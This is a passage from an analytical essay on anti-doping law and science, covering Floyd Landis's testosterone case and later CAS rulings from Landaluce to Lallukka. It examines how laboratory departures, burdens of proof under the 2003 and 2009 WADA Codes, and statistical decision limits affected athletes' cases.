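The forensic chemist Robert Blackledge (2009) criticised LNDD's measurements in *Bad Science*, a review in *Clinica Chimica Acta*. He called the T/E ratios unreliable. He found that LNDD had extracted the steroids badly, that the epitestosterone peak overlapped with another and barely rose above the background noise, and that monitoring a single ion broke both the laboratory's own procedure and WADA's rules. He criticised the isotope test for uncertain peak identification, unsuitable standards, overlapping peaks and manual integration. He thought LNDD should have let the instrument's software calculate the results, because technicians who set the peak limits by hand might bias them.

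USADA had already lost the T/E charge when he wrote, but his criticism of the ratio still matters as evidence, because a small, noisy epitestosterone peak could easily turn a ratio of 5 into one of 11. His weakest argument about the isotope test concerns the software, since automatic correction produced false positives in the control urine in May 2007. Overlapping peaks are a better objection, because no recalculation could separate them.

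Bowers (2009) published a rebuttal, *Advocacy versus impartial scientific review*, in the same journal. He objected that Blackledge had reviewed only part of the data, and he offered what he called an impartial review of the isotope results. Bowers worked for USADA and had testified for it, so readers had reason to doubt his impartiality, though that does not make his chemistry wrong.

Bowers had a good example of how looking at errors in isolation can mislead people. The public had searched the 370 pages that Landis posted online, and one result was *The Wiki Defense*, in which Arnie Baker argued that bacteria had contaminated the B sample. His evidence was that the laboratory's printout showed too much epitestosterone in a form that bacteria release. Bowers replied in his article on the anti-doping system that the software had mislabelled the peak, which came out at the wrong time for epitestosterone.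 The A sample did not show the same excess, testosterone showed no matching change, a separate marker of bacterial growth was absent, and the urine had travelled frozen. All of this was in the laboratory's documents, and bacterial contamination would not have affected the isotope test anyway.

In his letter, Faber called the conviction unsafe even if LNDD had measured everything correctly, because it rested on a single piece of evidence from a test without a validated error rate. He compared Landis to a suspect whom the police find only by searching a DNA database. He said he would gladly exchange the whole debate about the data for one validated statement of, say, 99.9 per cent confidence that the finding resulted from doping.

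No laboratory could give him that number from the test alone, because it also depends on how many of the riders were doping, as the invented example shows. A laboratory can reasonably publish its false-positive rate and leave the tribunal to weigh the rest. The comparison with a database search is also a little unfair to LNDD, which ran the isotope test only after the T/E screen had given it a reason to.

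### Data, experts and money

Landis would have had difficulty developing Berry's objection at a hearing, even with a sympathetic panel. He would have needed LNDD's isotope results for a large number of people known to be clean, and a documentation package about one athlete's sample does not include those.

An athlete also struggles to get the data on his own sample. Landis had no right to see LNDD's operating procedures, and his was the first doping case in which anyone produced the raw electronic files. Faber (2008) argued in *The Winnowing* that WADA's Technical Document on documentation packages let laboratories avoid handing over the full data. By contrast, the law obliges the Dutch Forensic Institute to give the defence everything it needs. Faber wrote that neither he nor the defence had ever got a good look at Landis's data.

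That goes too far, since Landis's experts watched the recalculation from the raw files, and Bowers counted more than 4,000 pages of laboratory evidence. But the page count doesn't show whether the relevant pages were included, and nobody could recover the runs that LNDD's technicians had overwritten. The dispute over access also had a criminal side. In November 2011 a French court convicted Landis in his absence over the hacking of LNDD's computers and gave him a suspended sentence.

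Fischer and Berry understood that WADA kept the information secret because athletes might use it to beat the tests, but they thought openness in science mattered more. The worry is real, since USADA had obtained an email describing how a rider with enough money could work out exactly how long a dose of EPO, a drug that increases red blood cells, stays detectable. But it applies mainly to sensitivity. A rider could use a table showing how long each dose stays detectable, but it is hard to see how he could use the fact that the test wrongly flags one clean person in 400.

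Even with full data, an athlete needs somebody to interpret it. Most people with experience of these tests work in accredited laboratories, whose ethics code discouraged testimony for athletes, and the appeal panel preferred such experts on disputed points. The athlete also needs money. Landis's defence cost $2 million, towards which he raised $478,354 from 1,765 donors. An athlete who earns little from sport could not afford that, and the presumption would stand even if the laboratory had broken the rules.

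In some cases the athlete has the advantage. Bowers pointed out that the best-paid athletes earned tens of millions of dollars a year while anti-doping work was badly underfunded. Anti-doping organisations also had little power to compel witnesses or obtain documents, so the laboratory's result was often their only evidence. Before 2009, the rules prevented them from answering an athlete's public attacks.

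Besides the audits, the presumption of compliance is supported by test samples that WADA sends to laboratories, some of which the staff cannot distinguish from ordinary samples. Without the presumption, an anti-doping organisation would have to prove every step again in each case, and a rich defendant could exhaust it with disputes about matters as remote from the result as the lifting rings.

These checks give some reason to trust a laboratory's routine work, but they are weaker evidence that it avoids false accusations. Most of WADA's test samples came from people who had taken a banned substance, so they mainly show whether a laboratory misses doping. Bowers also defended a harsher rule than the one Landis faced. He wrote that the athlete had to show that a laboratory's mistakes caused the finding, but under the 2003 Code the athlete only had to prove a departure from the rules to shift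 the burden to USADA.

Much of the unfairness comes from the limits on disclosure, which WADA could relax without giving up the presumption. A tribunal could still presume that a laboratory followed the ISL while requiring the laboratory to hand over its procedures, its raw files and a record of every discarded run. The laboratory already has these, so handing them over would take much less work than proving each step. Experts are harder to supply. Bowers recommended an Australian practice in which both sides' experts testify together and question each other. This would help a panel follow the science, but the athlete would still have to find an expert.

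*Antidoping science*, a later article, proposed that laboratories report the validity of their tests and the likelihood of false positives. It also called for results to be confirmed with a different technology and, ideally, on an independent sample, neither of which the usual B analysis provides.

### What Landis admitted

On 30 April 2010 Landis emailed Steve Johnson, the chief executive of USA Cycling, an account of his doping from 2002 to 2006. Cyclingnews obtained a copy and reported it in *Landis confesses to doping, implicates Armstrong and Bruyneel*. In a May interview for ESPN's *Landis admits doping, accuses Lance*, he said he had doped for most of his road career, including during the 2006 Tour. He listed EPO, testosterone, human growth hormone, frequent blood transfusions, female hormones and a single experiment with insulin.

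This contradicted his sworn testimony of May 2007. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Landis denies taking testosterone*, he had told the first panel that the only banned substance he had ever taken was cortisone, which the cycling authorities had approved for his injured hip.

But Landis did not admit the offence that the panels had found. He told ESPN that he had used growth hormone in 2006 but no synthetic testosterone that season, and that there "must be some other explanation" for the result. He conceded that this would sound foolish, since he had used testosterone in other Tours. BBC Sport's *Lance Armstrong's Team RadioShack attacks Floyd Landis* (2010) reported the same position. The U.S. Attorney's Office later described a narrower denial, that he had not used testosterone from outside the body immediately before Stage 17. That wording does not rule out earlier use in 2006,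 but it may be the prosecutors' summary rather than Landis's own words.

Landis did not say in a later interview that he had taken testosterone before Stage 17, though one of his answers is easy to misread as a full confession. In November 2010, during a discussion of his regret at having doped, the journalist Paul Kimmage asked him what he would do if he could start again. In the published transcript, *The Gospel According to Floyd*, Landis answered that he would do everything the same and "just admit it, afterwards", and he agreed that he meant when he tested positive in 2006.

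The American courts did not settle whether the laboratory was right either. In August 2012 Landis admitted defrauding his donors by telling them that he had never used performance-enhancing drugs. He agreed to repay them, and in return prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years. His admissions of other doping were enough to prove his claim false, so nobody had to decide what he took in July 2006.

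### A doper's denial

Landis's remaining denial deserves little weight. He had lied about his drug use under oath, and he had spent four years and other people's money fighting this result, so admitting it was correct would have meant admitting that his entire defence was baseless. He did have less to lose by 2010, when he had served his ban, lost his title and confessed to so much that one more drug would hardly have mattered. His admitted use of growth hormone does not explain the isotope finding, since growth hormone is a protein and has no obvious way to lower the carbon-13 in a testosterone metabolite.

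Landis's admission makes the finding more credible. In the invented example with a specificity of 95 per cent, 53 per cent of the positives were right when 100 of the 1,000 riders used testosterone. If 500 used it, the test would catch 250 of them and wrongly flag 25 others, so 91 per cent of the positives would be right. A rider who had used testosterone in earlier Tours belongs in a group more like the second. But the test's specificity is the same in both groups, so the admission does not answer Berry's criticism. It also does not make up for the flaws in the single-ion T/E confirmation or recover the overwritten runs.

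Landis's admission is even less useful for judging whether the presumption is fair, because the presumption also applies to athletes who have not doped. A clean rider with the same laboratory result in 2006 would have had the same trouble getting the files, finding experts and paying for them. Bowers named four other athletes who confessed after scientists had believed their denials, including the sprinter Marion Jones. Those cases give experts a reason to be wary of denials, but they cannot show how often laboratories accuse innocent athletes, who have nothing to confess.

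Landis's account is better evidence about doping that laboratories missed. He said he had used testosterone in several seasons from 2002 and had injected EPO for weeks in 2003 without testing positive at that year's Tour of Spain. If he was telling the truth, the sensitivity of the tests, the other figure Berry wanted, was poor.

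## Findings set aside, and the 2009 change to the rule, 2006 to 2010

Landis proved three departures from the laboratory rules at his first hearing and still lost his title. In the same years, two other athletes escaped bans by each proving a single departure, in both cases from a rule about which technician could handle which bottle. Under the 2003 wording, any departure shifted the burden of proof to the anti-doping organisation, and the two athletes won because it could not satisfy the panel that the departure was harmless. In 2009 WADA changed the wording so that an athlete had to prove more before the burden shifted.

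### Landaluce and the different-analyst rule

The Spanish cyclist Iñigo Landaluce won the 2005 Dauphiné Libéré, a stage race in France, and tested positive for testosterone. The laboratory was LNDD, according to Pedal Magazine's *Landis To Use Landaluce Verdict in his Defence* (2006). The Spanish federation acquitted him in May 2006, according to Doping.nl's *TAS 2006/A/1119 Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI) c. L*, a summary in an online library of doping decisions. The UCI appealed to CAS and asked for a two-year ban, but CAS rejected the appeal on 19 December 2006.

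Landaluce relied on a rule in the ISL of the time that a "different analyst must perform" the analytical procedure on the B sample. The analyst who had tested the A sample could still set up the instrument for the B sample, check its performance and verify the results. According to Rediff (2006), CAS accepted his argument about the analyst but dismissed most of his others.

An American Arbitration Association panel later quoted the key passages of the award in its decision on the sprinter LaTasha Jenkins. According to these passages, one LNDD analyst carried out the whole B analysis and also several late steps of the A analysis, dissolving the extract, moving it to a vial and injecting it into the GC/MS instrument. Douwe de Boer, who also observed the testing of Landis's B sample, argued for Landaluce that the rule barred anyone from touching both samples. Jacques de Ceaurriz, LNDD's director,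 conceded that the analyst had touched both and that the laboratory's records showed it. He put the overlap at 10 per cent and blamed the workload.

The UCI now had to prove that the departure had not caused the finding, and it offered only assertions. It argued in writing that the departure could not have produced a positive result unless somebody showed that the analyst had made an error, which put the burden of proof on the wrong side. At the hearing its lawyer added that any departures were insignificant. The panel observed that nobody had shown whether the departure caused the finding. Since the UCI had to show that it did not, the panel exonerated Landaluce, though it stressed that its ruling "does not constitute a declaration of innocence", as Cyclingnews' *CAS acquits Landaluze on technicality* reported.

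Laboratory directors had told WADA that the rule complicated their work, especially in small laboratories, and that code numbers already protected athletes by keeping analysts from knowing whose urine they were testing. They also thought the rule too rigid because nobody could realistically prove that an analyst's involvement in both tests had made no difference. The panel called this reasoning rational and plausible, but WADA had kept the rule after hearing it, and arbitrators could not change the rule.

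Landis hoped to use the decision in his own defence. It was less useful to him than it looked, because a different analyst had run the isotope test on each of his two samples, and the rule allowed the first analyst to double-check the second's work.

In *FINA v. Oliva*, a panel of the international swimming federation soon went further than CAS. One analyst had opened both of the swimmer's bottles and extracted steroids from both samples. The panel cited Landaluce's case and held that this departure from the rules was serious enough to acquit. In the passage the Jenkins panel quoted, the swimming panel goes directly from the departure to the acquittal, omitting the step in which the federation may prove the departure harmless.

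### Jenkins: the same departure at two laboratories

Jenkins won a 100 metres race in Heusden, Belgium, on 22 July 2006, two days after Landis gave his Stage 17 sample. The accredited laboratory in Ghent found norandrosterone, a breakdown product of the steroid nandrolone, at 7.8 nanograms per millilitre in her A sample and 12.3 in her B sample, against a limit of 2. The accredited laboratory in Cologne then ran the isotope test on both samples. USADA put the difference between the norandrosterone and the reference steroids at about 10 units, when 3 was enough for a positive. Jenkins's own expert, David Black, accepted that the data showed norandrosterone in her urine.

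The laboratory evidence against her was much stronger than the evidence against Landis, and she had far less money than he did. The director of a law school clinic at Valparaiso University and four students represented her. The panel ordered USADA to produce some of the laboratories' operating procedures, which Landis had no right to see.

Both laboratories had divided the chemistry between analysts. In Ghent, the analyst who extracted the steroids from the A sample also did a later chemical treatment on the B sample. In Cologne, two analysts did different stages of the work on the A sample and swapped stages for the B sample. Both directors maintained that this complied with the ISL because no analyst had done the same step on both samples.

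The panel disagreed. The rule referred to a single "analytical procedure" and listed the only tasks that the A analyst could also perform on the B sample. Larry Bowers, USADA's main scientific witness, who had helped draft the rule, testified that both laboratories appeared to have broken it. Black said the rule guarded against an analyst repeating an innocent mistake or deliberately making the B result match. USADA objected that drafters worried about malice would hardly have required the same laboratory to test both samples. That is a fair point about malice, but it doesn't address the risk of a repeated mistake.

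USADA had a much better answer on causation than the UCI had. Two laboratories had found the same steroid by different methods. Bowers explained that even if the Ghent analyst had contaminated the urine with nandrolone, this could not have produced the positive in Cologne. The panel rejected the argument because Cologne had broken the rule too, writing that "Two wrongs do not make a right". It held that USADA could not meet its burden with either laboratory's result, or with both together.

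This is weak reasoning about evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the departure gave each laboratory a 1 in 100 chance of reporting a false positive. If the errors were independent, the chance of both laboratories reporting one would be 1 in 10,000. Cologne's departure makes its result a less reliable check on Ghent's, but the result is still evidence. Under the Code, a departure meant that the organisation had to prove the departure harmless, not that the finding was worthless. The directors had also testified that the control samples gave normal results, which the panel did not mention when it considered causation.

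Two points support the panel. The athletics federation's rule required proof that a departure did not "undermine the validity" of the finding, whereas the Code required proof that it did not cause the finding. A result can be correct even if the procedure was unsound, so the federation's wording is arguably harder to satisfy. Jenkins had also argued that USADA should at least call the analysts to testify that nobody had tampered with the samples, but USADA called only the two directors, who testified by telephone.

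The panel set the results aside in January 2008 and ended the case against her. It said it had not found that the departure caused her results, and had not decided whether she had used a prohibited substance.

The panel also wrote that because athletes are strictly liable, laboratories must be held strictly to account. This is close to what Christopher Campbell had proposed in his Landis dissent, though the panel said it agreed with the Landis majority. It did follow the majority on Jenkins's second complaint, which concerned a rule that two scientists must review each positive result and document the review. Jenkins wanted a signed statement that the review was independent and the finding reliable. The ISL did not require one, so the panel found no departure from it.

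### Mayo: a departure that did not save the athlete

The Spanish cyclist Iban Mayo tested positive for EPO at the 2007 Tour de France. According to Doping.nl's *TAS 2007/A/1444 UCI c/Iban Mayo & RFEC*, the Paris laboratory found EPO in his A sample, and the Lausanne laboratory confirmed it in a second opinion. The Ghent laboratory tested a first portion of the B sample and reported an inconclusive result, and the Sydney laboratory agreed. The Paris laboratory then tested a second portion and found EPO. The Spanish federation acquitted Mayo twice, and the UCI appealed to CAS.

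Mayo complained that the transport packaging had lacked an additional seal, but the panel held that this was not a departure from the rules, and it had no doubt from the custody records and testimony that the urine was his. He did prove one departure, which was that the Paris laboratory failed to take a fresh portion of urine when it changed its method during the A analysis. The panel nevertheless accepted the second B result as confirmation that the A sample contained EPO, and in August 2008 it banned him for two years.

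The departure affected only the A analysis, so the later B result gave the UCI separate evidence, whereas in Landaluce's case it had no unaffected result. The B result was not ideal evidence, because it came from the laboratory that had reported the first positive, after another laboratory had failed to confirm it.

### Proving a negative

Anti-doping organisations sometimes proved that a departure from the rules was harmless. USADA persuaded the first Landis panel that the late linearity check had done no harm. It could do this because that check guards against one kind of error, which can be measured.

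The different-analyst rule guards against any mistake that one person might make twice, so when a laboratory breaks it, the organisation has no particular error to rule out. Agreement between the A and B samples is also less reassuring, because the same person may have made the same mistake with both. This is why breaches of a rule that has little to do with chemistry led to positive results being overturned when so many of Landis's technical complaints did not.

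Even so, the organisations could have called the analyst, or pointed to clean control urine that had passed through the same hands in the same batch. If enough urine remained, an analyst who had touched neither sample could have tested it again. These steps would not have excluded every possible error, but the standard was comfortable satisfaction, which is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The panel in Landaluce's case asked for evidence and got none, whereas the Jenkins panel made the burden almost impossible to meet by giving no weight to the evidence it received.

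### The Beijing hammer throwers

Two Belarusian hammer throwers, Vadim Devyatovskiy and Ivan Tsikhan, won silver and bronze at the Beijing Olympics in August 2008, and both tested positive for testosterone. Their T/E ratios were between 6.7 and 8.1, and the Beijing laboratory reported that the isotope test confirmed the testosterone came from outside the body. The IOC took their medals in December.

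On appeal, the parties first disputed which version of the burden-shifting rule applied. The 2003 Code was still in force during the Games, but the IOC had already put the 2009 wording into its own rules. The panel in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Arbitration CAS 2009/A/1752 Vadim Devyatovskiy v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)* (2010) refused to apply the 2009 wording. The IOC had promised to follow the Code in force and had written contradictory rules, so the panel resolved the contradiction against the IOC. The athletes therefore had to prove only a departure. One of the three arbitrators, Yves Fortier, had chaired the Jenkins panel.

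The athletes' main scientific complaint was that the isotope results varied too much between the A and B samples. The table shows how many units more negative each steroid was than pregnanediol, the reference steroid. The limit was 3 units, and the laboratory gave its uncertainty as 1 unit.

| Steroid | Tsikhan A | Tsikhan B | Devyatovskiy A | Devyatovskiy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Androsterone | 2.93 | 1.76 | 0.19 | 2.02 |
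| Etiocholanolone | 2.61 | 1.80 | 0.62 | 2.24 |
| 5-beta-androstanediol | 3.34 | 4.19 | 3.71 | 3.38 |
| Testosterone | 6.16 | 6.80 | 4.63 | 5.07 |

The laboratory had used different instruments for the two samples. Paul Scott, the athletes' expert, replied that a change of instrument should shift the results for all the steroids in the same direction by a similar amount, and these results had not shifted together. Wilhelm Schänzer, the Cologne director, testified for the IOC that steroids can behave differently in an instrument's furnace, but he had not brought the data. The panel found a departure from the rules because the explanations were speculative, WADA's documents lacked guidance, and the laboratory had failed to hand over part of its operating procedures, which the panel had ordered it to produce.

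The IOC then had to prove that the variation had not caused the findings. It succeeded for Tsikhan, because his testosterone values were far past the limit and had changed little. The panel was not satisfied that it had done so for Devyatovskiy, whose values Schänzer himself called borderline. Schänzer said he would have looked at the athlete's earlier steroid results before reporting a positive. The laboratory had never received them, and when an IOC expert tried to introduce them on the second day of the hearing, the panel ruled that it was far too late.

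The distinction between the two men is sound. Devyatovskiy's androsterone value differed by 1.83 units between his two samples. An error of that size in the other direction would lower his A sample's testosterone value from 4.63 to 2.80, below the limit, but would lower Tsikhan's only to 4.33, which is still above it.

The second departure concerned the sequence file, which records each vial's position and the order in which the instrument tests the vials. The file in the athletes' documentation packages did not match the result sheets. Four months after the athletes raised this, the IOC disclosed that the laboratory had assembled the file from several runs. An analyst had interrupted the testing and swapped vials by hand, and at least one other athlete's sample was in the same sequence. The laboratory said its staff had checked the vials' positions, but it had no record of the checks.

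Under WADA's custody document, laboratories "should" record all movement of a sample's portions, and the panel treated the failure to do so as a departure. The first Landis majority had read "should" as making such records optional when LNDD did not record transfers inside the laboratory, so an athlete's chance of proving a departure depended partly on how a panel interpreted the word.

The panel saw no sign that anybody had mixed up Tsikhan's vials, and the independent expert, Anthony Butch, did not think the laboratory had lost control of them. Fox Sports' *CAS reinstates Olympic medals for hammer throwers* reports that CAS still held both men's tests invalid because the laboratory had not respected international standards, and said they should get their medals back. The summary at the head of the award calls strict application of the rules the "quid pro quo" for strict liability, which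 is in effect what the Jenkins panel had said.

Part of the IOC's difficulty was that someone else held the evidence, a problem athletes usually face. The IOC told the panel that the Beijing laboratory was independent and that the IOC could not compel the former director to testify. He eventually answered questions by telephone but could not explain why one vial appeared in two positions, and the laboratory never sent the explanation it had promised. Under the 2003 wording, once the athletes had proved a departure, these missing explanations counted against the IOC.

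According to Doping.nl, the IOC re-analysed Tsikhan's sample from the 2004 Olympics in 2012 and reported that it contained metandienone, another steroid. That makes it more likely that he also doped in 2008, but it does not correct the faults in the Beijing laboratory's records.

### The 2009 wording

WADA's Code of 2009 kept the presumption and changed what an athlete must prove to rebut it.

| Question | 2003 Code | 2009 Code |
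|---|---|---|
| What must the athlete prove? | A departure from the ISL | A departure that "could reasonably have caused" the finding |
| To what standard? | Balance of probability | Balance of probability |
| What must the organisation then prove? | The departure did not cause the finding | The departure did not cause the finding |
| To what standard? | Comfortable satisfaction, under the general rule on proof | Comfortable satisfaction, as the official comment states |

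The change in the last row would have helped athletes in one respect. The first Landis majority let USADA prove on the balance of probability that a departure from the rules was harmless, and the 2009 comment makes clear that this is not enough.

The comment explains how the rule works but gives no reason for the change. The IOC defended the new wording at CAS by arguing that it helped "to avoid any doubt" about the rule's scope, which treats the change as a clarification. The panel disagreed and called it a substantial change. The panel was right, because the 2003 text did not require athletes to show any link between the departure and the finding. The dates do not explain the change either. WADA approved the new text on 17 November 2007, after the Landaluce decision and the first Landis award, but before the Jenkins panel announced its result.

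The panel also called the change a reversal of the burden of proof, which goes too far. The athlete must now show a realistic possibility that the departure caused the finding, and the organisation must still prove that it did not. At one point the panel said the athlete had to prove that the departure "had reasonably caused" the finding, which is much harder. A tribunal might be sure that a mislabelled tube could have caused a positive, but put the chance that it did at only one in ten. On the natural reading of the 2009 text, that is enough to require the organisation to prove that the mislabelling did not cause the positive.

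The invented runner with the unsigned log could no longer shift the burden just by proving that the signature was missing. She would also need a reason to think that her sample could have been mixed up with another while nobody was recorded as having it. It would probably be enough that another athlete's portion went through the same door within the same minute, but she would probably fail if hers was the only sample in the laboratory that day.

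The ISL also changed. The edition in force from 1 January 2009, when the new Code took effect, still required the same laboratory to test the B sample but no longer required a different analyst to do it. The IOC pointed this out when Devyatovskiy and Tsikhan accused the Beijing laboratory of breaking the older rule. An athlete in Landaluce's position in 2009 therefore could not have shown a departure from the ISL on this ground.

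If WADA had kept the different-analyst rule, Jenkins would probably have lost under the new wording, but Landaluce might still have won. Landaluce could have argued that one person might have made the same mistake with both samples. Jenkins would have had to give a believable explanation of how separate mistakes in Ghent and Cologne could point to the same steroid.

### LNDD's departures under the 2009 wording

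Both Landis panels applied the 2003 wording. How they would have judged the three departures in his case under the 2009 text can only be inferred from the evidence they heard.

The single-ion error would probably still have shifted the burden. Another substance with the same ion could have made the testosterone peak look larger than it was, and the jump in the T/E ratio between the screening tests and the confirmations gave Landis a reason to doubt this measurement. USADA could have replied that nobody had identified such a substance in his urine. But the laboratory could have ruled one out by monitoring three ions, so it would be odd to require Landis to identify one. USADA would then have lost the T/E charge, as it did in 2007, because it had no evidence that the error was harmless.

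The late linearity check would probably not have shifted the burden. Landis would have had to show that the instrument could have become non-linear after the June check and recovered by the end of July, while the controls run with his sample still looked normal. He would also have had to show that the fault could push his 5-alpha value past the limit. Jeanine Jumeau's calculation at the appeal suggests that any effect would have been far too small to do that.

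The argument based on the untidy corrections would probably have failed too. A crossing-out without initials can matter if it hides a mix-up of samples, but USADA's evidence at the first hearing made a mix-up unlikely.

The first hearing would therefore probably have ended the same way, with the T/E charge dismissed and the isotope charge upheld. USADA succeeded in proving that two of the departures were harmless, but it would not have had to do so.

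The new wording might have mattered more for the isotope runs that LNDD's technicians overwrote. If a panel had agreed with Campbell that deleting them was a departure, Landis would first have had to show, under the 2009 text, that the deletions could reasonably have caused the finding. But any proof that the deletions hid a failed control would have been in the deleted files, and the rule does not specify whether a plausible suspicion is enough when the laboratory has destroyed the evidence.

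## Method challenges and the later Codes, 2011 to 2027

Landaluce, Jenkins and the Beijing hammer throwers all won by showing that a laboratory had broken a procedure, and they did not have to show that the test was unsound. Donald Berry had raised the question of whether doping tests in general were sound, and the presumption of compliance does not cover that question. Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals, challenged both the procedure and the method. He lost on the procedure but won his case because the International Ski Federation (FIS) could not justify the threshold between a positive and a negative result.

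### A ratio for growth hormone

According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, a WADA officer took Veerpalu's blood in Otepää, Estonia, on 29 January 2011. The accredited laboratory in Cologne reported that it contained manufactured human growth hormone.

Growth hormone raises the same difficulty as testosterone, because the body makes it too. Measuring the total amount does not help, since the body releases the hormone in about ten pulses a day and its concentration can vary 500-fold. The test therefore measures the ratio between slightly different forms of the molecule, called isoforms. The body makes these in fairly constant proportions, but the manufactured drug contains only one. An injection adds that isoform and causes the others to fall, so its ratio to them rises.

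The laboratory measures the ratio with two sets of antibody-coated tubes, kit 1 and kit 2. WADA's 2010 guidelines set a decision limit for each kit, above which the laboratory reports a positive. For men, the limits were 1.81 for kit 1 and 1.68 for kit 2. An athlete had committed a violation only if both kits gave a ratio above their limits in both samples. Veerpalu's result closest to its limit was 2.00, from kit 2 on the B sample.

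The FIS doping panel banned him for three years. It thought it could check whether the laboratory had followed the rules, but could not review a method that WADA had approved. On that view, an athlete could never challenge an approved method before the federation that was charging him.

### Two burdens of proof

The CAS panel reviewed the method and held that FIS had to prove, to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, that the test was scientifically reliable, including its decision limits. The presumption applied only to whether the Cologne laboratory had carried out the test properly, which Veerpalu had the burden of disproving.

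He had several complaints about procedure. Nobody had recorded the temperature of the cool box for the first five hours. The blood took 42.5 hours to reach Cologne, although a guideline recommended 36, and the laboratory waited another 23 hours before separating it in a centrifuge. The panel rejected all of these complaints.

Veerpalu also argued that the laboratory's accreditation was out of date because the manufacturer had since changed the coating of the tubes. The panel thought the change too small to matter. More importantly, it said that accreditation concerns a laboratory's ability to carry out a test correctly. Decision limits have nothing to do with that ability, and no accreditation procedure evaluated them. The Landis appeal panel had been greatly reassured by an auditor's silence, but an auditor's approval of the Cologne laboratory was no evidence that 1.68 was the right decision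 limit.

### Forty-eight samples

WADA wanted a specificity of 99.99 per cent, so that only 1 clean sample in 10,000 would exceed the limit. It calculated the limits from a study of 300 athletes in 2009. Many of the samples contained too little hormone to use. Men of African origin tended to have higher ratios than white men, so WADA could not combine the two groups. It applied the higher group's limits to everyone. WADA did this to protect clean athletes, but it meant that the limits were based on only 45 samples for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2.

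A study of 48 samples has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of including a value that occurs once in 10,000. A statistician therefore has to fit a curve to the measured values and extend it to the point beyond which only 1 in 10,000 should fall. Two curves can fit 48 values about equally well and still give different limits that far out. WADA found that both the lognormal and the gamma distribution fitted its data, and it chose the lognormal because that gave higher limits.

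WADA then checked the limits against new data. The first check added 38 samples for kit 2, one of them an extreme outlier, so WADA had only 142 suitable male samples for that kit when it published the limits in June 2010. A second check used 352 male samples for kit 2. The lognormal curve no longer fitted these larger sets, so WADA switched to the gamma curve. The second check gave limits below the published ones, and WADA took this as confirming them.

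The panel accepted that the lognormal curve fitted the new data badly, but the confirmation did not persuade it. If WADA had kept the original curve, the new data would apparently have given significantly higher limits. The panel also observed that the population of athletes should follow the same distribution over time, whichever samples WADA collected.

A second problem was that WADA had left some high values out of the checks because it thought the athletes had doped. Veerpalu objected that WADA could not know whether they had doped or had naturally high ratios. If some were clean, leaving them out would make the limit too low, and the test would wrongly flag people like them. The panel could not tell which samples WADA had excluded or whether it had been right to exclude them. It recommended that future studies record a reason for every exclusion.

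FIS also changed its account of the calculations. Osquel Barroso, a science manager at WADA, had written that the limits came from the lognormal curve. FIS revealed the switch to the gamma curve only in December 2012, six months after the hearing. The panel did not think anybody had meant to mislead it. But FIS had produced no evidence that outside scientists had reviewed the calculations, so only FIS and WADA knew exactly how WADA had set the limits.

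In March 2013 the panel overturned the ban. It stressed that the test itself was reliable and that the limits were not necessarily wrong, and said many factors suggested Veerpalu had taken growth hormone. He won because FIS had the burden of proof, so the doubt about the limits counted in his favour.

### Sinkewitz and Lallukka

Laboratories stopped reporting growth hormone findings after the decision. Owen reported in *Human growth hormone testing poised to resume* that WADA let testing resume in August 2014 with revised limits. In the meantime, two other athletes with positive tests tried to use Veerpalu's argument. The table gives all three men's ratios.

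| Measurement | 2010 limit | 2014 limit | Veerpalu | Sinkewitz | Lallukka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sample, kit 1 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 2.62 | 2.45 | 3.74 |
| A sample, kit 2 | 1.68 | 1.87 | 3.07 | 2.43 | 2.82 |
| B sample, kit 1 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 2.73 | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| B sample, kit 2 | 1.68 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.34 | 2.65 |

The German cyclist Patrik Sinkewitz lost his case in February 2014 and received an eight-year ban because it was his second violation. According to a CAS announcement, *Cycling doping hGH eight year suspension imposed on Patrick Sinkewitz*, the panel thought Veerpalu had won essentially on technical issues, such as FIS's late and incomplete disclosure. This understates the Veerpalu decision, which also relied on the number of samples.

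The Sinkewitz panel held that the decision limits were only a recommendation to laboratories about what to report, not a definition of doping. It could therefore set them aside and ask experts whether Sinkewitz's ratios were abnormal. The German anti-doping agency's experts were sure the ratios were abnormal, and the panel preferred their experience of doping analysis to the more general doubts of Sinkewitz's experts. It distinguished Veerpalu's case as borderline, because his ratio of 2.00 was close to the limit.

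The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014) quotes this passage, which seems to contain a slip. The panel compared Veerpalu's 2.00, which came from kit 2, with 1.81, the limit for kit 1. Veerpalu was 19 per cent over the correct limit of 1.68, and Sinkewitz was 39 per cent over it. The distinction still holds, but it is less sharp than the panel made it look.

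The panel could reasonably treat distance from a doubtful limit as evidence, because an error in the limit is less likely to explain a result far above it. But without a reliable limit, the panel had only the experts' impression of what is normal, which has no known error rate. Diathesopoulou pointed out in *From Veerpalu to Lalluka* that if the limits are only guidance, a panel could in principle convict an athlete whose ratio is below them.

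Juha Lallukka, a Finnish cross-country skier, had the highest ratios in three of the four measurements. Two Finnish tribunals cleared him because of Veerpalu's case, and WADA appealed. By then WADA had commissioned a new study from two independent teams of statisticians, at McGill University in Montreal and Paris Descartes University. The teams used 21,943 samples, including 5,092 from men for kit 2. They listed their exclusions, which were nine athletes who had admitted using growth hormone or accepted a sanction. They kept three positives that athletes were still contesting. A journal had accepted the paper after peer review.

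In November 2014 the CAS panel found that this answered all three earlier concerns. Lallukka objected that WADA was applying new limits to an old sample, but the panel treated the limits as evidence, so the ban on retroactive rules did not apply to them. The panel suspended him for two years, less time already served. It let him keep his results from the periods when he had been free to compete, because WADA could not answer the Veerpalu decision with documents until June 2014.

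The new study was far better than the old ones, and the statisticians did not have to extend their fitted curve nearly as far beyond the data. The limits still depend on that curve, because even 5,092 samples would have only about a 40 per cent chance of including a one-in-10,000 value. The kit 1 limit stayed the same, and the kit 2 limit rose by about a tenth, to 1.87.

All four of Veerpalu's ratios are above the revised limits, although the 2.00 only just is. He would probably have lost if WADA had done the better study first. That doesn't mean the panel was wrong to clear him, because the kit 2 limit had been too low according to WADA's later figures, and in 2013 nobody could have said by how much.

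### The presumption of scientific validity

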